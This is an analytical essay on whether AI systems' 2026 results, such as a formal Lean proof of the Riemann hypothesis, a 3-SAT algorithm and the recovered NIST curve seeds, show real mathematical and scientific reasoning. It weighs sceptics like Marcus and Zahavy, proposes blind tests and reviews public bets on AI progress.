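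When a company announces that its AI has solved a famous problem, it may have picked the one that happened to suit the AI. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis answers this doubt because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, people had singled it out long in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### The idea behind the proof

The number of primes up to x fluctuates around its expected value, and each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to the fluctuation. If the zero's real part is b, the height of its wave grows like x^b. When x is a trillion, a zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave with a height on the order of a million, the square root of a trillion. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave about 250 times higher. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no wave grows faster than the square root of x.

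*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps.

1. Show that certain sums over the primes never rise much above √x anywhere in a long window. A window might run from a million to a billion, and there are windows as far out as one likes.
2. Suppose that some zero had a real part greater than 1/2. Its wave would eventually be too high to fit under this ceiling, so there is no such zero. (Other waves might hide the crest, so this step takes careful analysis.)
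3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the second step has ruled out, so all of them lie on the line.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. That step builds on an argument by Stepanov that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones. If we can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions, because each solution accounts for ten of the 1,000 zeros.

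Mathematicians normally show that a polynomial's zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. Alpöge singled out Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain, about √x lifts for a sum over the primes up to x, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

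### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, and written versions ran to over 250,000 pages. Despite its length, the proof took the Lean community about a day to check.

People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose how to state it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools confirmed it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, one of them in only 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms,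 which rules out a hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

A human proof happened to appear on the same day and can be compared with it. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they had found with the help of AI models.

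On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accept it.

### Marcus's objections

Two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misinterpreted it.

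He argued first that the proof had needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have done it alone. He is right about the guidance on the Riemann hypothesis, and may be right that AI could not have managed without it. But this does not generalise to AI mathematics as a whole. An internal Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without help, and OpenAI's model solved most of its problems from a single prompt. The August result on the zeros also required a new idea, and the people involved supplied only encouragement. Expert guidance seems to extend what the models can do, but they can prove important theorems without it.

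Marcus also stressed how much the proof relied on Lean, which he regards as a symbolic AI system, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines written by hundreds or thousands of people. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. This is a good point about where such success might be repeated, but it exaggerates the library's part, because a model that can write its own library depends less on people having written one first. The Riemann proof added 17 million lines of its own. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September, which took 13 million lines and required it to develop several advanced theories.

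Lean itself matters more because it shows clearly whether each attempted proof is correct, which makes a long search worthwhile. But over half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who have spent years on formal proofs, judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". Marcus predicted that networks would need symbolic tools for long, reliable reasoning. The manuscripts without Lean code are evidence against this, but not decisive, because OpenAI's model may have used such tools while it worked, and its reinforcement learning may have relied on automatic checks.

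Marcus's third objection was that the result might not be very innovative. He had not heard of anyone drawing general lessons from the proof or finding new techniques in it, but two days was hardly long enough to tell. The Lean and Mathlib communities referred to "the new ideas in this proof", and Alpöge's account names one, the chain of theta lifts. Marcus also called 250,000 pages "hardly elegant", which was a fair criticism until Sernau's version appeared three days later. The evidence of new ideas is stronger in the other cases. Maynard saw a new idea in the August result, and a 3-SAT algorithm that broke a 27-year-old barrier must contain something that nobody had put together before.

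Finally, Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. According to Boston Review, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already grouped chess with mathematics in the 1950s, listing both among the milestones that computers would reach within a decade. Buckmaster also spoke of a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in September, speaking as a mathematician about his own field.

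The comparison with Deep Blue fails as a description of the method. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, while Claude's 650 failed ideas are a lot for a mathematician but very few for a brute-force search. Deep Blue could also only play chess, whereas the systems that produced these results are language models that worked on questions as different as prime numbers and switches. The comparison may turn out to be better as a prediction about consequences. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Believers in scaling and sceptics disagree about whether the ability carries over to such work, and proving more theorems won't settle that question.

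### Proofs that people can't read

Mathematicians have a different complaint. They want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a computer's approval. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results of November 20 by how "digested" they are. The first, about an equation for idealised fluids, has a proof that people can read. The second, about Navier–Stokes, has a clear general strategy but still needs a properly written proof. The Riemann proof is the least digested of the three.

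Human readers have made some progress in understanding it. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Readers who want to know why those statements are true still have to consult the Lean code. Torres quotes Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years. The 3-SAT paper has a similar problem, and its host site labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

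Unreadable proofs could even do harm. Mathematicians value some problems mainly for the methods that people develop while trying to solve them. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Once people know the answer, fewer will spend years trying to understand why it is true.

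The best evidence on the other side comes from Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine, an expert on the zeta function. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, Lamzouri confirmed Claude's August result by a more intuitive route and then went beyond it. Claude's proof didn't explain enough for him, but it showed him where to look. He compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, where people would dig carefully to learn how it came to be there.

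Some of the obscurity also comes from bad writing, which AI can help to fix. The blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer mentions a colleague who got Claude to write a clearer version of one of OpenAI's papers. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof comes in a compact edition and a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines. Obscurity affects how much mathematicians gain from the proofs and how soon anyone can judge whether their ideas are new, but not whether the proofs are correct.

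### What the proofs refute and what they leave open

Some sceptics used to say that language models could only recombine known answers. This is false if it means answers already in the training data, because the literature contained no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT and no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A weaker claim is that models only recombine known ideas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Torres, says that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians also build new proofs mostly out of old ideas, so the weaker claim does not distinguish models from people.

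The proofs are much weaker evidence of how well language models can do work that nobody can check mechanically. Long searches work in mathematics because a bad idea eventually fails the check, but a legal strategy or an explanation of a strange experimental result may look convincing for years before anyone finds the flaw.

These proofs also leave open how well models choose problems. People chose the 4,000 that OpenAI's model tried, and people have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A partial exception came in August, when Claude switched to working on the share of zeros without being told to. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research and not just solve the problems people give it. But specialists already knew the question, and raising the percentage would obviously count as progress. It's harder to think of a question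 that nobody has asked and that turns out to matter.

Building theories is harder still. A theory consists largely of definitions, and Lean can check what follows from a definition but not whether the definition was worth making. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained much theory, but mathematicians had designed that theory decades earlier. Avigad and colleagues support formalising mathematics on a large scale but fear that doing it hastily will cause "lasting damage".

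Mathematicians could run a blind test of whether models can propose useful new concepts. In each of several fields, they would collect definitions and conjectures that models had proposed on their own, mix them with ones from experienced researchers, rewrite them all in the same style and publish them without names. After three years, they would count how often other people had used each one to prove something they cared about. If the models' proposals were used as often as the researchers', sceptics would have to give up the idea that models can solve problems but can't pose them. If mathematicians rarely used the models' proposals, while models went on proving famous theorems, that would be good evidence that proving theorems and building theories are separate abilities, and that scaling has so far mainly produced the first.

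## New scientific hypotheses

A mathematician can give a model a problem and have a computer check the proof. In science, the problem is often an unexplained observation, and somebody has to think of an explanation before anyone can test it.

### Three kinds of inference

In the 1840s, astronomers could not explain the motion of Uranus. Kepler had concluded by induction, which means generalising from observations, that planets move in ellipses. Astronomers could use Newton's law of gravity to calculate where Uranus should be on a given night, which is deduction, or working out consequences, but the planet was never quite there. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling it off course, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. His suggestion was an abduction, which means proposing a cause that would make a surprising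 observation unsurprising.

Abduction can produce a false hypothesis. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's law of gravity predicted, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet as the cause. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it but never found it. The error was in Newton's law, which Albert Einstein replaced in 1915 with the general theory of relativity. So an abduction can propose a new fact under the old laws, as with Neptune, or a new law. New laws are much rarer, and the boldest claims about what language models can't do are about proposing new laws.

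### Einstein's falling man

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, thinks language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't perform abduction. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as its example.

1. When Einstein began, Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Mercury was the only known anomaly, and people had an explanation for it in Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.
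2. Einstein couldn't deduce the new theory either, because its basic assumptions didn't follow from anything physicists already accepted.
3. He found the main assumption by imagining physical experiences. A man falling off a roof feels no gravity. In a sealed box accelerating through empty space, dropped objects all hit the floor together, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the effects of acceleration and gravity are the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.
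4. A model trained on text has no experience of falling to draw on, and nobody had yet written the principle down.
5. So such a model could not have taken this step.

Zahavy concedes that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the equations. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had them, but gave up on the right approach because they wrongly believed it didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. It took them two years to recover. Zahavy thinks a model could find such a mistake by dropping one assumption after another.

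But prediction errors aren't the only reason to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, a body's mass appears twice, once as its resistance to being pushed (mᵢ) and once as the strength with which gravity pulls it (m_g):

mᵢ × acceleration = m_g × g

Experiments had shown that the two masses were equal to within about one part in a billion, which is why all bodies fall equally fast. Newton's theory did not explain why the masses were equal. Einstein called the law of equal fall "uncommonly peculiar" and valued the equivalence principle because it explained that law. So he did have a surprising result to explain, and a model trained on text could have found it in the textbooks.

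Step 4 also proves less than it seems to. Einstein had never accelerated through empty space. He combined ordinary facts about falling, which people have written about at length. A model would have to predict what happens in the box, but it wouldn't obviously have to feel anything. Zahavy's evidence that feeling mattered is largely Einstein's account of his own thinking, and such accounts can be wrong.

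Zahavy's remedy is a world model in which a system can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift, rather than only watch. This is close to LeCun's view that text contains too little information about the physical world. Developers could also give a language model such a simulator as a tool, so even if Zahavy is right about the model alone, the two together might be able to form new scientific hypotheses.

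Zahavy divides Einstein's thought experiment into two parts, imagining a revealing situation and explaining what happens in it. According to Zahavy, ARC-AGI puzzles already test explanation, because they give too few examples for statistical induction. The best models now do very well on the first three versions of ARC-AGI. Researchers still dispute whether models can think of the right situation to imagine, which hardly any physicists managed in 1907.

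### Stopping the training data in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

The 1911 cutoff is a poor choice for testing Zahavy's claim. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could learn the jump from its training data and would only have to find the equations, which Zahavy already thinks a model could plausibly do. Testing whether a model can make the jump would require data that stops before 1907.

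A more detailed proposal, the Einstein test, isn't tied to relativity.

1. Developers submit the design of their system and their training procedure.
2. Only then does a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough. It collects what people knew beforehand, and the system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time, without pointing out the facts that later proved crucial.
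4. The system can ask for experiments. Experts supply any result that people could have obtained in that period, and carry out the experiment if they have to.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. Because the committee chooses the breakthrough late, developers can't prepare for a particular one. The third step is hard to do fairly. In 1907 few physicists thought gravity needed a new theory, so a tester who asks for one reveals part of the discovery.

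### Models that have read only old books

A few researchers have begun to train "vintage" language models, which learn only from historical text. Michael Hla trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, which excludes relativity and quantum theory. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

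Levine and colleagues want to see whether vintage models can arrive at inventions made soon after their training data ends, such as Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. So far they have tried an easier test, in which they showed the models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. One model received a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Writing them is impressive for a model that has never read about a digital computer, but it is still far from inventing a computer.

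Keeping later knowledge out has proved difficult. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the current version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in through misdated documents and through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. AI transcription software sometimes adds modern facts too. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train talkie in conversation, and after this training an earlier version answered in the style of web lists.

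There is also too little old text. The 260 billion tokens are about 1 percent of what a large modern model trains on, and people have to scan all of it from paper. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

If talkie failed to invent Turing's machine, we would learn almost nothing about what language models can do in principle. By the usual formula (6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens), its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, thousands of times fewer than the largest runs of 2025. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text. The twin did better overall on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved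 the gap. Nobody expects even the twin to make a discovery in physics, so both sides would predict that talkie would fail.

A success would be hard to interpret for a different reason, because the idea might have leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. If that model made several later discoveries without leaks, it would be strong evidence against Zahavy. If it failed, a believer in scaling could fairly object that it was much weaker than the models of 2026, and that the amount of text written by 1906 limits how much it could be improved.

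### Inventing the laws of physics

Researchers can test a leading model without retraining it if they make up the laws it has to discover. Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, giving each model five trials in each of three worlds.

| World | What happens there | Trials passed |
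|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A steady push gives a steady speed, and things stop the moment the push ends | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | Heavy things fall faster, and smoke and flame rise of their own accord | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every quantity one can measure directly shrinks by 1 percent a second | 0 of 15 |

The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. In one from Decay World, a weight on a spring swung 10 centimetres at first but only 3.7 after 100 seconds, which is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰. The models had to find the rules, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Before the trials, Zhang fixed the prompts, predictions and pass marks in a file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

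In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model reverted to ordinary physics and assumed that energy was what decayed. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if energy shrank by 1 percent a second, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds. Models also often failed to recognize that a single law governed a spring, a cup of tea and a spinning top.

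This resembles what happened with Vulcan, when astronomers kept the physics they knew and made the observation fit. But the scoring was harsh. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for the F = mv world in all five trials but failed three of them because it organised the rules badly. If organisation hadn't counted, nine of the 15 trials in that world would have passed instead of six. A model could also fail for using a forbidden word, such as "energy", even just to say that it didn't apply. Zhang reports no scores for people, so we don't know whether a good physics student would pass. Newer models have also come out since.

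The self-reviews are more worrying, because a scientist needs to be able to notice when a hypothesis is false. In 30 trials the model made a mistake in its rules or predictions, and in 22 of those its review reported no mistake. The models had no experiments to correct them, which makes the test harder than ordinary research but also shows how much they may depend on such correction.

### Solving problems from published papers

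Another approach is to take a recent paper, remove the solution and ask a model for one. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues did this in *AInstein* (2025) with 1,214 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The models, which couldn't search the web, drafted, criticised and revised each solution. A language model then judged whether it was feasible and complete.

The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 74 percent of the problems, depending on which model was its outside critic. The other two solvers succeeded on less than half. GPT-OSS-120B matched the published solution only 17 to 19 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were really solving the problems, because a model that just remembered the papers would have matched the published solutions more often.

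The low match rate counts against memorisation, but "succeeded" means only that the proposal looked good to a judge. Nobody carried out the proposals, whereas the published solutions had gone through experiments. In a blind comparison on newer problems, 20 experts also preferred the models' solutions, judging that they would better solve the problem in 73.5 percent of the comparisons where the experts had a preference. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and they too were judging proposals on paper.

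The individual failures are more informative about abduction. One problem was to speed up AI agents that work through their steps one after another. The published solution used a trick from computer processors, which guess what they will have to do next and start on it early. Both models that Mishra and colleagues describe suggested more routine improvements, such as storing earlier results. Mishra and colleagues saw this repeatedly and concluded that models use familiar methods well but rarely bring in an idea from a distant field. This may no longer be true of the best models. Claude's contributions to the Riemann proof drew on areas of mathematics that Alpöge knew little about.

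### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Two Stanford experiments show how much an expert's first impression of an idea can mislead. In the earlier one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a research idea about language models, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Then 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas were the AI's. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

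The people may not have submitted their best ideas. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The agent could choose from 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. The reviewers' judgments were also inconsistent. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, and the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

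For the later experiment, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
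|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Once people tried the ideas, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, which shows that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas beforehand. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that they were worse.

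Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. The lesson about measurement still holds, and using a model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' novelty scores with experts' on 1,381 ideas. The models gave reasons much like the experts' but quite different scores. *HindSight* (2026) gave idea generators only the literature up to a certain date and checked 200 of their ideas against later papers. The ideas that a model had rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. A truly original idea might match nothing for years, so this doesn't prove the ideas were bad, but it is a reason to ignore claims of novelty that rest on a model's rating.

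### Where the NSA's numbers came from

The clearest real example of a model proposing a correct explanation comes from cryptography. In 2000, the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a "seed" number for each curve without explaining where it came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves it could break.

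Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation anyone had for where the curves' seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, was said to have made them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then to have forgotten the wording. People spent years trying to guess it.

*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not a sentence. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

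Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program that produces the same seeds. He had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, so he had no obvious reason to be lenient. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, while a seed is one of roughly 10⁴⁸ possible numbers, so a wrong theory would have essentially no chance of reproducing even one. The method yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA left out the rest.

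This was a clear case of abduction, and Claude found the answer after a false memory had misled people. A sceptic can fairly reply that the answer was a new fact rather than a new law, closer to the discovery of Neptune than to the theory of relativity, and that starting a random number generator from the clock is standard practice. Still, people had had years to try it. The more important limitation is that a computer could test each guess immediately. Claude's success therefore fits the pattern of the mathematical results, and it doesn't show what models can do when a guess takes months to test in a laboratory.

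### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that seemed to fill this gap. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

CNN (2026) then reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

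Two groups searching the same kind of data could easily find the same system independently. If that happened here, the Copenhagen work would be good evidence that Claude had found something real. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without a full record of what the agents received and what people told them to look for.

Even an undisputed discovery would have been weak evidence of abduction, because the agents had found something that needed an explanation, which is useful, but hadn't explained it. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. If Claude predicted the system's function and a laboratory confirmed the prediction, that would be much more direct evidence that models can form new hypotheses.

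### Explanations in sealed envelopes

To settle this question, researchers have to know what the model could have read, record its hypothesis, and then do the experiment. They could start with unpublished results, which require no new experiment. In 2025, microbiologists including José Penadés reported that an AI system given only introductory information had proposed a hypothesis that agreed with their own unpublished findings. But one match doesn't show how often such a system is wrong, and the Copenhagen dispute shows that laboratories would have to keep their results away from every AI system until the test was over.

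In a larger test, laboratories in several fields would contribute observations that puzzle them. A model whose training data ended before the observations were made would propose an explanation for each, with no hints from people, and specialists from other laboratories would do the same. Each explanation would have to come with a prediction that would probably be false if the currently favoured view were true. The organisers would seal and date every explanation, including those their authors had little faith in. Other specialists would estimate how likely each prediction was to be true without knowing its source, and an independent laboratory would then test the predictions.

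The estimates matter because anyone can make safe predictions that come true. Suppose the specialists give each of ten predictions from the model a 10 percent chance. If their estimates are right and the predictions are independent, five or more will come true in only about one test in 600. Five or more correct predictions would show that the model had understood something the specialists had missed.

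If models did about as well as the competing specialists in several fields, sceptics could no longer reasonably say that models can't perform abduction. Zahavy could still argue that they can't invent a new law. To test that, the organisers could let some models choose their own puzzles from the published literature, as Einstein did when he decided that gravity needed a new theory. The result might take decades, because new laws are rare. A sceptic who relied on this narrower claim would have to admit that almost every working scientist would fail the same test.

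If the models' bold predictions nearly always failed while the specialists' often held up, believers in scaling would have a serious problem, especially if the same models were still proving famous theorems. Those believers could blame a lack of laboratory experience and train models on records of real experiments. If the next two generations did no better, it would be hard to keep believing that skill at checkable problems leads to scientific insight.

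## Bets and dated forecasts

Sealing the explanations would stop anyone from revising a prediction once the result was in. A bet can do the same for the larger dispute, because both sides have to agree in advance on the task, the deadline and the judge. The odds also show how confident they are. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not write a top-quality mathematics paper on its own by 2030. He would collect $250 if he won and pay $750 if he lost. Those terms make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of losing is below

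250 / (250 + 750) = 25 percent

so Litt had put an upper limit on what he thought AI's chances were.

### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022, the image model DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when a prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such errors. A commenter, Vitor, replied that the errors came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that truly fixing them would be about as hard as building a complete artificial mind.

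Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, the best image model would generate ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander declared victory after three months, using images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted the images for one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted two for DALL-E 3. Metaculus forecasters had also been too optimistic, giving a 90 percent chance that a model would succeed in 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). When the deadline came, GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern ruled for Alexander.

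Allowing ten images per prompt made the test lenient. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have passed about 77 percent of the time. The leniency didn't decide the result, because GPT-4o's images were all correct on the first try.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found a longer prompt that produced a failure. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

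The bet's outcome refuted Vitor's prediction about those five scenes, but it couldn't show that a model could draw every scene someone might describe. It also couldn't show that scale had fixed the errors, since the terms allowed an image model of any design.

### Marcus's tasks for 2029 and 2027

In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered him a bet, which had grown to $500,000 by the time Fortune (2022) published the terms. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

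- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The kitchen task looks furthest from being achieved. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

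Marcus made a second bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none of them physical, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needed to be about 91 percent confident for the bet to be worthwhile. Both pledged to donate their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the winner only chooses the charity. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance.

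In early September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". Some of Cotra's forecasts for 2026, which Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored in August, are relevant to the same tasks. The verdicts below are interpretations of the evidence, since the panel of judges will make the final decision.

| Task | Met by December 2026? | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Not shown | Marcus counts it as unsolved |
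| Answer questions about a new novel | Not shown | Small models track characters and objects in stories better than people, according to the entity-tracking study, but that is only part of the task |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Not shown | Marcus says models still make things up |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly | ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra as efficient as people in small new games |
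| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Not shown | Marcus has the same complaint |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not shown | The best public models in METR's tests fail half of the 27-hour tasks |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Planned Obsolescence calls AI agents' writing poor |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Planned Obsolescence, for the same reason |
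| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Disputable | Anthropic reports that Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without help |
| Turn published proofs into checkable ones | Probably | Xena reports that an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem |

So Marcus's count now looks slightly too low. For the last task, the two men later agreed on a test of 20 papers from different fields. The papers may cite only results that are in existing formal libraries or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them. These papers are probably easier than Fermat's Last Theorem, but a single failure would count as a loss.

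Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. The discoveries look most likely, and the judges may then have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as "Nobel-caliber" science even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Litt made his bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the detailed terms. The AI had to write a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computation. Litt himself would judge it.

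In August 2026 Litt conceded the bet, more than three years early. No AI paper had yet met the standard, but he expected one very soon. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had assumed a model able to write one such paper could write any of them. But the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". They still lacked many human skills but compensated with superhuman abilities in others. Litt's account therefore supports the believers' view of how fast the models would improve, as well as the sceptics' doubts about how general their abilities are.

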